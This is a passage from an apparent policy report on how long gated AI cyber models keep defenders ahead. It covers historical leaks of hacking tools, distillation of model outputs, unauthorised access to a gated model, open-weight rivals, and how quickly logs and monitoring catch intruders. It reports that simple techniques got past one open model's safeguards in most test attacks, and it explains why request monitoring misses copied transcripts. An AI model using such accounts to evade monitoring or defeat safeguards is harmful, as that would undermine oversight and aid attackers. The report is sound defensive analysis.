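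Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same range as a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning. A cut of that size would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's exchanges, and the upper figure is close to the total Anthropic reported in February. Collectors have also adapted to each earlier defence.

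The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would be risky in a gated programme, because if the provider wrongly suspected a hospital's security team, the team could unknowingly act on slightly wrong advice.

A provider that monitors requests to its model won't detect someone copying transcripts of past conversations, because the copying involves no new requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts and so did not need to send Claude the questions in them. Vetted customers also hold transcripts, and under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitoring records will be stored on customers' systems too. A thief who copied a testing firm's archive would get months of worked examples from a gated model, already sorted by people who know which attempts succeeded. No such theft from a customer of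 a gated programme is publicly known. A provider could reduce the risk by requiring customers to delete old transcripts, but customers would then have fewer records to search after a break-in.

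## How fast a leak does harm and whether it can be undone

A leaked tool does no harm until somebody uses it. Until then, the owner can limit the damage if it knows about the leak. Criminals began using Hacking Team's exploits within a day of their leak. The two worst attacks using the NSA's leaked exploits came weeks after the leak and did enormous damage, even though a patch had long been available.

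### Hacking Team's Flash exploits

The files that a hacker published from Hacking Team on July 5, 2015 included exploits for Adobe Flash Player, which many web browsers then used to play video and animation. Adobe had no patch ready. Criminals added the first exploit to six exploit kits, programs hidden on web pages that try one exploit after another on each visitor's browser. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits*, a post for the security company F-Secure, reported that Flash attacks began to rise on July 6. Adobe released a patch on July 8, and the attacks started to decline about two days later. According to SecurityWeek, criminals were using the exploit before the patch came out to spread Cryptowall, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment.

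A second Flash exploit from the same files spread almost as quickly. Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered* (2015) recorded four kits using it, one each from July 11, 13, 14 and 15. *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015) traced the exploits' rapid spread among several independent espionage groups.

The criminals who ran a kit could move this fast because they already had web pages that drew visitors and a program to install on the visitors' computers. They only had to add the new exploit.

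### WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue, the best-known of the NSA exploits that the Shadow Brokers published, used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for its own use. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the leak. *MACI NotPetya* (Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, 2023) gives the dates of the patch, the leak and the two attacks that followed.

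| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| May 12 | WannaCry | 59 | 28 |
| June 27 | NotPetya | 105 | 74 |

WannaCry was ransomware that spread from computer to computer by itself. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England's health service, it locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts had disruption, in many cases because they shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer.

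Before the attack, NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent alerts on March 17 and April 28 asking trusts to install the patch, but it could not force them to, and nobody was checking whether they had. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which the March patch would have protected. About 5% of the service's equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some of this was medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, that only the manufacturer could update. Two days after the attack, 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches.

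WannaCry would have done more damage if a security researcher had not found and activated a kill switch in its code on the first evening. When Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea for the attack, he told reporters at the White House, "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky" (2017).

The US and several allied governments attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. Once inside a company, it spread using EternalBlue and login details stolen from infected machines. It reached firms abroad through their network connections to infected companies. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had built no way to unlock the data, so victims could not recover it by paying.

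Patching gave less protection against NotPetya than against WannaCry. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) found that NotPetya spread more through stolen logins than through EternalBlue, probably because WannaCry had frightened organisations into installing the patch. NotPetya infected the whole network of one organisation that had patched 97% of its machines.

The White House put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp. Losses at individual companies are easier to trace. The shipping company Maersk estimated that its wrecked computers cost it as much as $300 million, Fortune (2018) reported, and the drug company Merck lost up to $670 million. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That is hard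 to reconcile with such large losses at multinational companies, unless ESET was counting infected machines rather than money.

Estimates of WannaCry's cost are vaguer. Bossert wrote only that the attack "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017), and the National Audit Office found that the health service had not worked out its own costs.

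The $10 billion in damage often attributed to the NSA leak is too high as a measure of what the leak alone caused. A press account quoted in *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020), for example, attributes more than that sum to North Korea's and Russia's use of the stolen tools. The leak made both WannaCry and NotPetya worse, and WannaCry depended on it. But if NotPetya spread mostly through stolen logins, it would have done some of this damage without EternalBlue. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

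### The action against cracked Cobalt Strike

Fortra could not disable cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, so it targeted the servers that criminals used to run them. Taking a server offline cuts its operator off from the copies of Beacon on victims' computers. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York issued an order that let Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat warnings among healthcare organisations, disrupt these servers. They could notify internet providers and national cyber-response teams, who would help take the servers offline. They also made copyright claims, because the criminals had altered the companies' code. Microsoft expected the criminals to "attempt to revive their efforts" and planned to continue the disruption.

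Police followed with Operation Morpheus in June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation. Britain's National Crime Agency led the operation, and Europol helped to coordinate it. Investigators flagged 690 IP addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them, or 86%, were offline by the end of the week.

In its 2025 update, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 web domains. Taking down a server after detecting it now took, on average, under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

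The 80% fall is in the number of copies that Fortra saw in use on a typical day, according to ITPro. It does not measure how many criminals still have the file. The number of servers online is roughly the number started each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts, so it would fall if Fortra removed servers faster, even if criminals kept starting just as many. For example, if servers used to last five weeks and now last one, the daily count falls by 80%. Fortra has not said how long servers lasted before the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from faster removal. Faster removal still hurts criminals, because an attack that takes a month may lose its server several times.

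Counts of internet addresses can also mislead. In *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, describes hundreds of addresses that appeared on two networks in December 2025. One network had 407 on December 15 and none a week later. Censys concluded that probably only three or four physical servers were behind all the addresses.

Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) makes Fortra's figure look less impressive. Of the control servers Recorded Future found in 2025 for the many hacking and testing tools it tracks, more than half belonged to Cobalt Strike, down from about two-thirds in 2024. It attributed the drop to a "slight decline" in Cobalt Strike detections and to its own decision to track more tools. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Fortra compared 2023 with early 2025 and counted only unauthorised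 copies, while Recorded Future's count includes legitimate testers and covers the year after most of Fortra's campaign. Fortra may well be right about the fall, but Cobalt Strike was still the most common tool of its kind.

Some criminals have probably switched tools. Recorded Future saw strong growth in RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell, although each had only about 2% to 5% of the servers. Most of the twenty leading tools are wholly or partly open-source, so a criminal who gives up on Cobalt Strike can download a free replacement, and no vendor has a licence to enforce. Brute Ratel was still among the top twenty tools three years after criminals cracked it. Police takedowns in general often had only a temporary impact, according to Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025).

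The campaign made cracked copies less convenient and more expensive to use, but Fortra, Microsoft and several police forces must keep working indefinitely to maintain that effect. Fortra could have easily disabled the program if it had run on Fortra's own servers.

### FireEye's countermeasures

FireEye released its detection rules in the same post that announced the theft, before anyone was known to have used the stolen tools. FireEye (2020) also listed the known flaws the tools relied on, so that organisations could patch them, and shared its countermeasures with the US Department of Homeland Security and other partners. It did not know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them. The rules helped in either case, but they also made the tools less useful to FireEye's own testers.

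An intelligence agency would find it harder than FireEye did to publish rules for detecting its stolen tools, because those rules could also expose operations still under way. FireEye had less to lose, because many of its tools were already public. The press account that Schneier quoted suggests that the NSA's tools were probably more useful to a thief, since the agency builds its own, while FireEye's red team mostly adapted malware it had seen in attacks.

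FireEye could use this remedy because it knew about the theft and the stolen files had recognisable contents. A gated model's developer might not have either advantage. Someone who stole a model could ask it for a new exploit each time, and rules written to recognise one exploit might miss the next.

### Revoking a login and recalling a file

A company that runs its model on its own servers can end a leak of access much faster than Fortra could remove servers. After the outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, but the group had already been using the model for two weeks. Closing the account instantly would have shortened the group's access by less than half of one per cent. Noticing the group on its first day would have prevented nearly all of its use.

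Revocation is also reversible, as Anthropic showed when it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the June order. A provider can therefore suspend an account on suspicion and restore it if the suspicion was wrong. A mistaken suspension can still do harm, since the customer may be a hospital in the middle of an attack, and a provider that has made that mistake once will be slower to act the next time.

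Closing an account stops new requests but does not take back what the user has already received. An intruder who used a gated model to write ten exploits would still have all ten. The provider could make them less useful by searching its records for the flaws the intruder had asked about and warning the makers of the affected software. This would be similar to FireEye's response, but it would be possible only if the provider still had the records.

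Nobody could revoke a stolen copy of the weights, because it would run without an account. The best available response would resemble the Cobalt Strike campaign, in which investigators find the servers and ask whoever hosts them to switch them off. A criminal service built on a stolen model would be easier to disrupt in one way, because it would need expensive chips that few hosting companies rent out, and its operators would have to move a very large file after each takedown. If the removal times matched Fortra's, the service might run for a week or two before it had to move.

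Microsoft saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, but a court in New York can't order an intelligence service to turn off its own computers. A state could also run a stolen model offline, whereas Cobalt Strike's servers have to be reachable by the computers they control, which is partly why scanning companies find them.

### How long owners took to notice

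Owners have usually taken much longer to discover a leak than to respond to it. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default. The right-hand column shows how much of each undetected period 30 days of records would have covered when the owner discovered the leak, if the owner had been logging the relevant activity.

| Case | Time before the owner found out | Share covered by 30 days of records |
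|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Two weeks | All |
| Shellter Elite, 2025 | About two months | About half |
| CIA hacking tools, 2016–2017 | About 11 months | About 9% |
| Google's AI documents, 2022–2023 | Well over a year | Less than 8% |
| Trenchant's exploits, 2022–2024 | Two and a half years | About 3% |

Every owner in the table except Google learned of its leak from someone else. Anthropic has also caught thieves and distillers from its own logs, but the table suggests that 30 days is a short time to keep logs. If an intruder behaved like the approved customer and went unnoticed for a year, the provider would have a record of only the last month, apart from anything its automated checks had flagged at the time.

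For customers exempt from retention, the right-hand column would be zero in every row. Anthropic can still check their requests as they arrive, but it would probably miss an intruder whose requests looked ordinary, as the Mythos Preview group's reportedly did. If Anthropic later received a tip about the intruder, it could close the account but would have no records of its own to show whether the intruder had asked for websites or for exploits. It would therefore not know whom to warn and, like Shellter, would have to ask someone else what had happened.

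Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the planned replacement, a careful customer could keep its own records for longer than 30 days, which would help when a leak is discovered late. But an intruder with the customer's administrator rights could delete those records, as Joshua Schulte deleted log files at the CIA. To prevent this, customers could send a second copy to a system that their ordinary administrators can't change.

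### A patch stops an exploit, not a model

Leaked exploits become less useful as organisations install patches, whether or not anyone finds the leaker. Attacks with Hacking Team's first Flash exploit fell within days of the patch, and emergency patching after WannaCry probably made EternalBlue much less useful to NotPetya.

Stolen weights would probably do their first harm more slowly than a leaked Flash exploit did. The thief would have to set up the hardware, find a flaw that affects the chosen target, and build a working exploit. That could take weeks, although a practised group would be faster. Patches would then block the thief's exploits one at a time, while the thief used the model to find more flaws.

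Suppose a new exploit stays useful for 60 days before most targets have patched. A thief who steals one exploit has 60 days to use it. A thief with a model that produces one such exploit a week would, after two months, have eight or nine useful exploits at any given time, because new ones would replace those that expired. If everybody patched twice as fast, the thief would still have about four. Patching can end the harm from a single stolen exploit, but faster patching would only reduce the harm from the model.

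Defenders with the same model can search the same software and fix what they find, so the thief's model would gradually find fewer flaws in well-maintained programs. Defenders would do worst where patches arrive late or never. English hospitals had 59 days and two official warnings to install one well-publicised patch before WannaCry, and many failed. Anthropic's first programme alone has found tens of thousands of serious flaws that need fixing. Old systems such as the Windows XP scanners would stay vulnerable to a stolen model for as long as hospitals used them, unless staff disconnected them from the rest of the network.

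A developer that discovered a theft of its weights would have a reason to give more people access to the model. Access is restricted so that defenders can use the model while attackers can't, but once a capable attacker has the weights, keeping defenders out mostly helps that attacker. The developer could give access to any organisation that could use the model to fix its own software, much as FireEye gave everyone its detection rules. It might keep its checks on people who want to write exploits, since other attackers would still lack the model. Like FireEye, it would have to announce the theft quickly, which would also tell its customers and investors that it had lost its most valuable property.

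## Whether rivals match the model before it leaks

If a rival company publishes a model as good as a gated one, attackers get the capability without stealing it. Keeping defenders out of the gated model then mostly helps attackers, as it would after a theft. How long a gate is useful therefore depends as much on how quickly rivals catch up as on the chance of a leak.

### What attackers used instead of Cobalt Strike

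Attackers who found Cobalt Strike harder to use could turn to free tools instead of waiting for another commercial one to leak. Sliver, an open-source tool from the American security-testing firm Bishop Fox, does many of the same things. In 2021 British and American agencies reported that Russia's SVR had used Sliver to keep access to victims' networks after a public report exposed its own malware. In 2022 Microsoft reported that state-backed groups and gangs involved in ransomware were using Sliver alongside or instead of Cobalt Strike. By early 2023 attackers had used Havoc, another free framework, against a government organisation.

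The switch began before the court order of March 2023, so the crackdown did not start it. Security companies had become better at recognising Beacon, which gave attackers enough reason to try other tools. But Recorded Future still counted Cobalt Strike as the most common tool of its kind in 2025, so many attackers kept using it even though free replacements were available.

A few skilled programmers can write a framework like Sliver, but very few companies can train a rival to Mythos. Attackers gain from an equally capable model only if its maker publishes the weights or guards access badly. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber already beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That did little for criminals, because OpenAI was vetting its users too.

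### How often two people find the same flaw

An agency that keeps a zero-day secret is betting that nobody else will find the flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, drew on rare access to more than 200 such flaws from 2002 to 2016. About 40% of them were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years between its private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to the key findings that Durusau reproduced on his blog.

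The study also estimated that another party would discover and make public about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. The figure for the first ninety days was under 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. At these rates, an agency could expect to have most of its exploits to itself for years.

Lawfare noted that the sample was small and perhaps unusual, and that Ablon and Bogart counted public disclosures. Critics of secret stockpiles worry more that a rival agency will find the same flaw and also keep it secret, which a count of disclosures can't measure. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, also disputed the lifespan, telling Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year and the maximum three.

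Ablon and Bogart's rates come from a period when people did the searching. Two searchers are more likely to find the same flaw when there are more searches and when the searches are more alike, and AI probably increases both the number and the similarity. A company can run many copies of a model at once, and models trained on similar material are likely to look in similar places. Suppose AI gave outsiders ten independent chances a year to find a given flaw instead of one, each with the old 5.7% probability. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or about 44%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the true factor surely differs between a popular web browser and an obscure industrial controller.

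The most striking case so far is from cryptography. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, both testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and not in anyone's software, so they had always been there to find, and cryptographers spend whole careers looking for such flaws.

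This is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than it first appears. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long either company was the only one with its finding. Other researchers also had a hint that the search was worthwhile. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Anthropic staff had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

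Still, two companies reached this kind of result within months of each other, and they warned in the joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. It would be unwise to plan on 6.9 years for software and mathematics that leading models can search well.

### The June order and GLM-5.2

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse powerful AI, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). One report also linked the order to suspected Chinese access. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, including American customers.

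Within days, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2. Cyber Security News dates the release to June 13, and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to June 16. Anyone could download the model, including the military intelligence users the order was meant to stop. Saxe estimates that running it takes eight specialised chips, which a criminal group could afford to rent. Cyber Security News's claim that it could run on consumer-grade hardware is hard to believe, because its roughly 750 billion parameters would fill 375 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits each.

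Security leaders then wrote to the government asking it to lift the restrictions. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* summarized their complaint as "Access limitations put defenders at a disadvantage."

On June 26 the government partly relented and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An unnamed source told Reuters there were more than 100 of them. Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public for the time being. The administration did not explain how it chose the organisations, and Fatimah quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers".

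Even the favoured American defenders lost two weeks of access to Mythos 5 because of the suspension. If rivals need six months to catch up, that is about 8% of the head start, and defenders outside the United States lost more. The suspension may have kept a hostile user out during that time, but the government has published no evidence of one. GLM-5.2 may already have made the order pointless, depending on how good it was.

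### What the tests of GLM-5.2 measured

Saxe wrote that many people found GLM-5.2 as good or nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited tests by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, in which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models.

Semgrep tested for one class of flaw, in which a web application hands over a record to anyone who supplies its number, without checking whether that person may see it. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Anthropic's Claude Code 32% to 37%, according to Cyber Security News. The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real flaws that the model reports:

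F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model that found a third of the real flaws and was right in half of its reports would score 40%. GLM-5.2 was therefore slightly ahead on a task that both did rather badly. It was also cheap, at about 17 cents per vulnerability. But eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that this was not a clean comparison of models, because Semgrep's higher-scoring pipeline used a purpose-built workflow.

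Graphistry tested AI models on 59 challenges in investigating security incidents. GLM-5.2 solved 28, the most of any open-weight model, and tied some setups that used proprietary models. Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's own software, so the surrounding tools affected the result. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. Zhipu did not answer Axios' request for comment.

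Neither company tested building working exploits or carrying out a long attack, which are the abilities the gates on Mythos mainly restrict. Government testers at CAISI came closer. They finished their assessment on July 8 and judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a public Anthropic model from February. In its full report, CAISI added that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

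*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got. GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 a run, against $85 for either Claude model.

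AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a long plan. Unlike well-protected real networks, the simulated ones had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reached a similar view. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short, well-defined tasks.

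Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in April. GLM-5.2 was therefore no substitute for the models the order covered, and the people who told Saxe otherwise overrated it. His main argument doesn't require the models to be equal, since a criminal can do a lot of damage with a model of February's standard if nobody is watching. But that doesn't mean the gate on Mythos 5 was already useless in June.

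### How far behind the open models are now

AISI put the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

For a few weeks, it looked as if rivals might not match the model before it leaked. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.2 and completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. But on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any program they chose. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

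Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement probably came from two months of further training. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conceded on Anthropic's behalf, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic benefits from making a competitor look reckless, but it was also admitting that one of its own leads had ended after about four months.

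Other testers thought GLM-5.3 was a little weaker than that. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model. On a cyber index run by the research group Epoch AI, it scored 160 and Mythos Preview scored 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

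The latest estimate, dated December 8, comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, the gated model at the centre of the June order. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

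| Open-weight model | Closed models of similar ability | Estimated gap | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on a simulated network | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months | AISI |

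The gap for GLM-5.3 looks larger partly because Epoch counted back from late October. It is four to five months if counted from the model's release in August. Attackers may care more about Epoch's count, since they have to use the best open model available at the time, and that model gets older until somebody publishes a better one.

Meanwhile, closed models have improved. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, though AISI had planted no route into it. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model in August, failed every time. A provider that keeps releasing stronger gated models can therefore stay several months ahead of attackers, but attackers will also become more capable.

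The lead also depends on the choices of a few companies. The open-weight models in these tests all came from Chinese developers. Attackers would have to wait longer if Zhipu and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, or if American companies prevented distillation of their models, to the extent that distillation speeds these developers up.

### How leaks and rivals together shorten the head start

The two threats fit into one calculation. Suppose that a rival publishes an equally good model *T* months after a gated one launches, and that leaks arrive at random at a constant rate of *r* a month. The chance that no leak has happened by month *t* is e^(−*rt*). The head start ends at the first leak or at month *T*, whichever comes sooner, so its expected length is the sum of those chances from launch to month *T*:

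expected head start = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

If rivals take six months to match the model (*T* = 6) and it has about a one in fifty chance of leaking each month (*r* = 0.02), the expected head start is (1 − e^(−0.12)) / 0.02, or about 5.7 months.

| Months until rivals catch up | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
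| 12 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

At the lowest leak rate, the main problem for defenders is that rivals catch up. Leaks shorten their six-month head start by about ten days, while doubling the time rivals need would add five months. At the highest rate, leaks are the main problem, and doubling the rivals' time would add about three days. A developer would then do far better to spend its effort on security.

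The formula assumes that a leak gives attackers the whole capability permanently. That is true of stolen weights but not of a borrowed login, so the two weeks of unauthorised use of Mythos Preview ended the head start only against the people in that group. The formula also assumes that a leak reaches all attackers at once. A spy agency would probably keep stolen weights to itself, so a hospital mainly worried about ransomware would keep most of its head start.

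A constant *r* is also doubtful. Anthropic has added partners and data centres since April, and each new model is more tempting to steal, so *r* probably rises over time unless security improves faster. *r* and *T* are not really independent either, because a rival that stole the weights or distilled the model would also catch up sooner.

The formula's most generous assumption is that defenders benefit from the first day. In practice they have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. If that takes two months, a head start helps only after its first two months, and the expected useful time is (e^(−2*r*) − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*. With *T* at six months, that is 3.7 months at *r* = 0.02, 2.7 at 0.1 and 0.6 at 0.5.

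### Whether defenders use the time

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an industry letter that called for decisive action to use "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories expected AI-driven attacks to become more numerous and more complicated within months.

Fasano and colleagues credited vetted defenders in Anthropic's first programme with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, an early count that later grew to well over 100,000. They did not say how many the software's makers had fixed, and no public total seems to exist. That number would best show whether the gate had worked, because fixing most of the flaws would be a great success, while a list of mostly unfixed flaws would mainly be a target for thieves.

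Fixing a flaw in public can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the finished update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only what an outsider could have seen on the day of each Firefox release. The model built working attacks against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The median time to develop an exploit in RAND's study was 22 days, though that was for flaws nobody had yet fixed.

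Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, including preparations, so the experiment cost more than those figures suggest. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. Their attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which they reported and Mozilla fixed in its October 27 release. They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until the updates are ready, then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week.

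People whose software updates more slowly can lose their head start on a flaw soon after the fix becomes public, well before rivals match the gated model.

Evidence from real attacks is mixed. In September, the security writer Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had not yet seen an increase in the use of zero-days. He thought this was because flaws several years old still work well for opportunistic criminals. If he is right, the biggest problem for many organisations is installing old patches, and early access to a gated model does little to help with that. Saxe was more optimistic in June. He wrote that defenders were fixing the flaws AI found far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones, but he gave no figures.

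A rush of critical flaws, including some in the web language PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab, made October harder and earned it the name "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) noted reports that emergency responders were strained, but saw this as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. He expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

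Cryptography may need a longer head start than ordinary software. Replacement standards already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect them, but an organisation has to change every system that relies on the old methods. The two companies had planned to spend several years on this and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. That could still take them almost seven months from the announcement, about as long as AISI's highest estimate of the gap between closed and open models. Most organisations have far fewer engineers and may need longer.

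## How much a count of past leaks can prove

How long the defenders' head start lasts depends partly on how often gated models leak, and nobody has measured that. To turn the known leaks of hacking tools into a rate, forecasters would need to know how many tools could have leaked and how long each was at risk.

### Nighthawk's clean record

It is hard to name a restricted tool that has certainly never leaked. In November 2022, Nighthawk, MDSec's testing tool, seemed not to have leaked. Dominic Chell, an MDSec director, told Computer Weekly that the firm knew of no illegitimate use. MDSec had turned away many more would-be buyers than it had accepted, because its export licences did not cover their countries. Still, Proofpoint said it was "incorrect and dangerous to assume" that attackers would never get hold of the tool, according to SecurityWeek.

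That record lasted two more years. MDSec's *Nighthawk 0.3.4* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the firm saw someone offering Nighthawk on a crime forum and on Telegram. Earlier offers had all been scams, but this seller had convincing evidence, so MDSec bought the copy. It was genuine, with the licence check removed, and MDSec used its watermarks to trace it to the in-house red team of a large American financial company. MDSec ended that customer's licences but never learned how the copy got out. The version dated from October 2022, so the copy could have been circulating for up to two years before MDSec saw it.

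By February 2025 people were openly sharing parts of Nighthawk. MDSec has heard of no attack that used them. It attributes this mainly to missing components and admits that it was partly luck. Whether Nighthawk counts as a leaked tool therefore depends on the definition, since strangers had it but apparently could not make it work. A count of advertisements would have included several leaks that never happened.

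### What the list of leaks leaves out

Brute Ratel had been on sale for about 17 months when researchers first caught attackers using it. Shellter's Pro Plus line had been on sale for about 26 months when criminals got the Elite edition, and Nighthawk leaked after three to four years. That is three leaks in about seven combined years on sale, or roughly 0.4 leaks per tool per year. But these tools are well known partly because they leaked. If five other tools had each been on sale for ten years without a leak, the rate for all eight would be three leaks in 57 years, or about 0.05 per tool per year.

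Nobody knows how many restricted hacking tools there are. Export licensing offices could start counting them, since Britain classes Nighthawk as "intrusion software" and requires a licence to sell it abroad.

Thefts that stay secret bias the list in the opposite direction. In a review of the Vault 7 theft that Senator Wyden made public, the CIA admitted that for "the vast majority of data on Agency mission systems", a quiet theft might also have gone unnoticed. If the public hears about only half of all leaks, the true rate is twice the rate calculated from public reports.

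RAND's study of zero-days avoided part of this problem by including flaws that were still secret, but it measured rediscovery, which can happen without any leak.

### The chance that one user leaks

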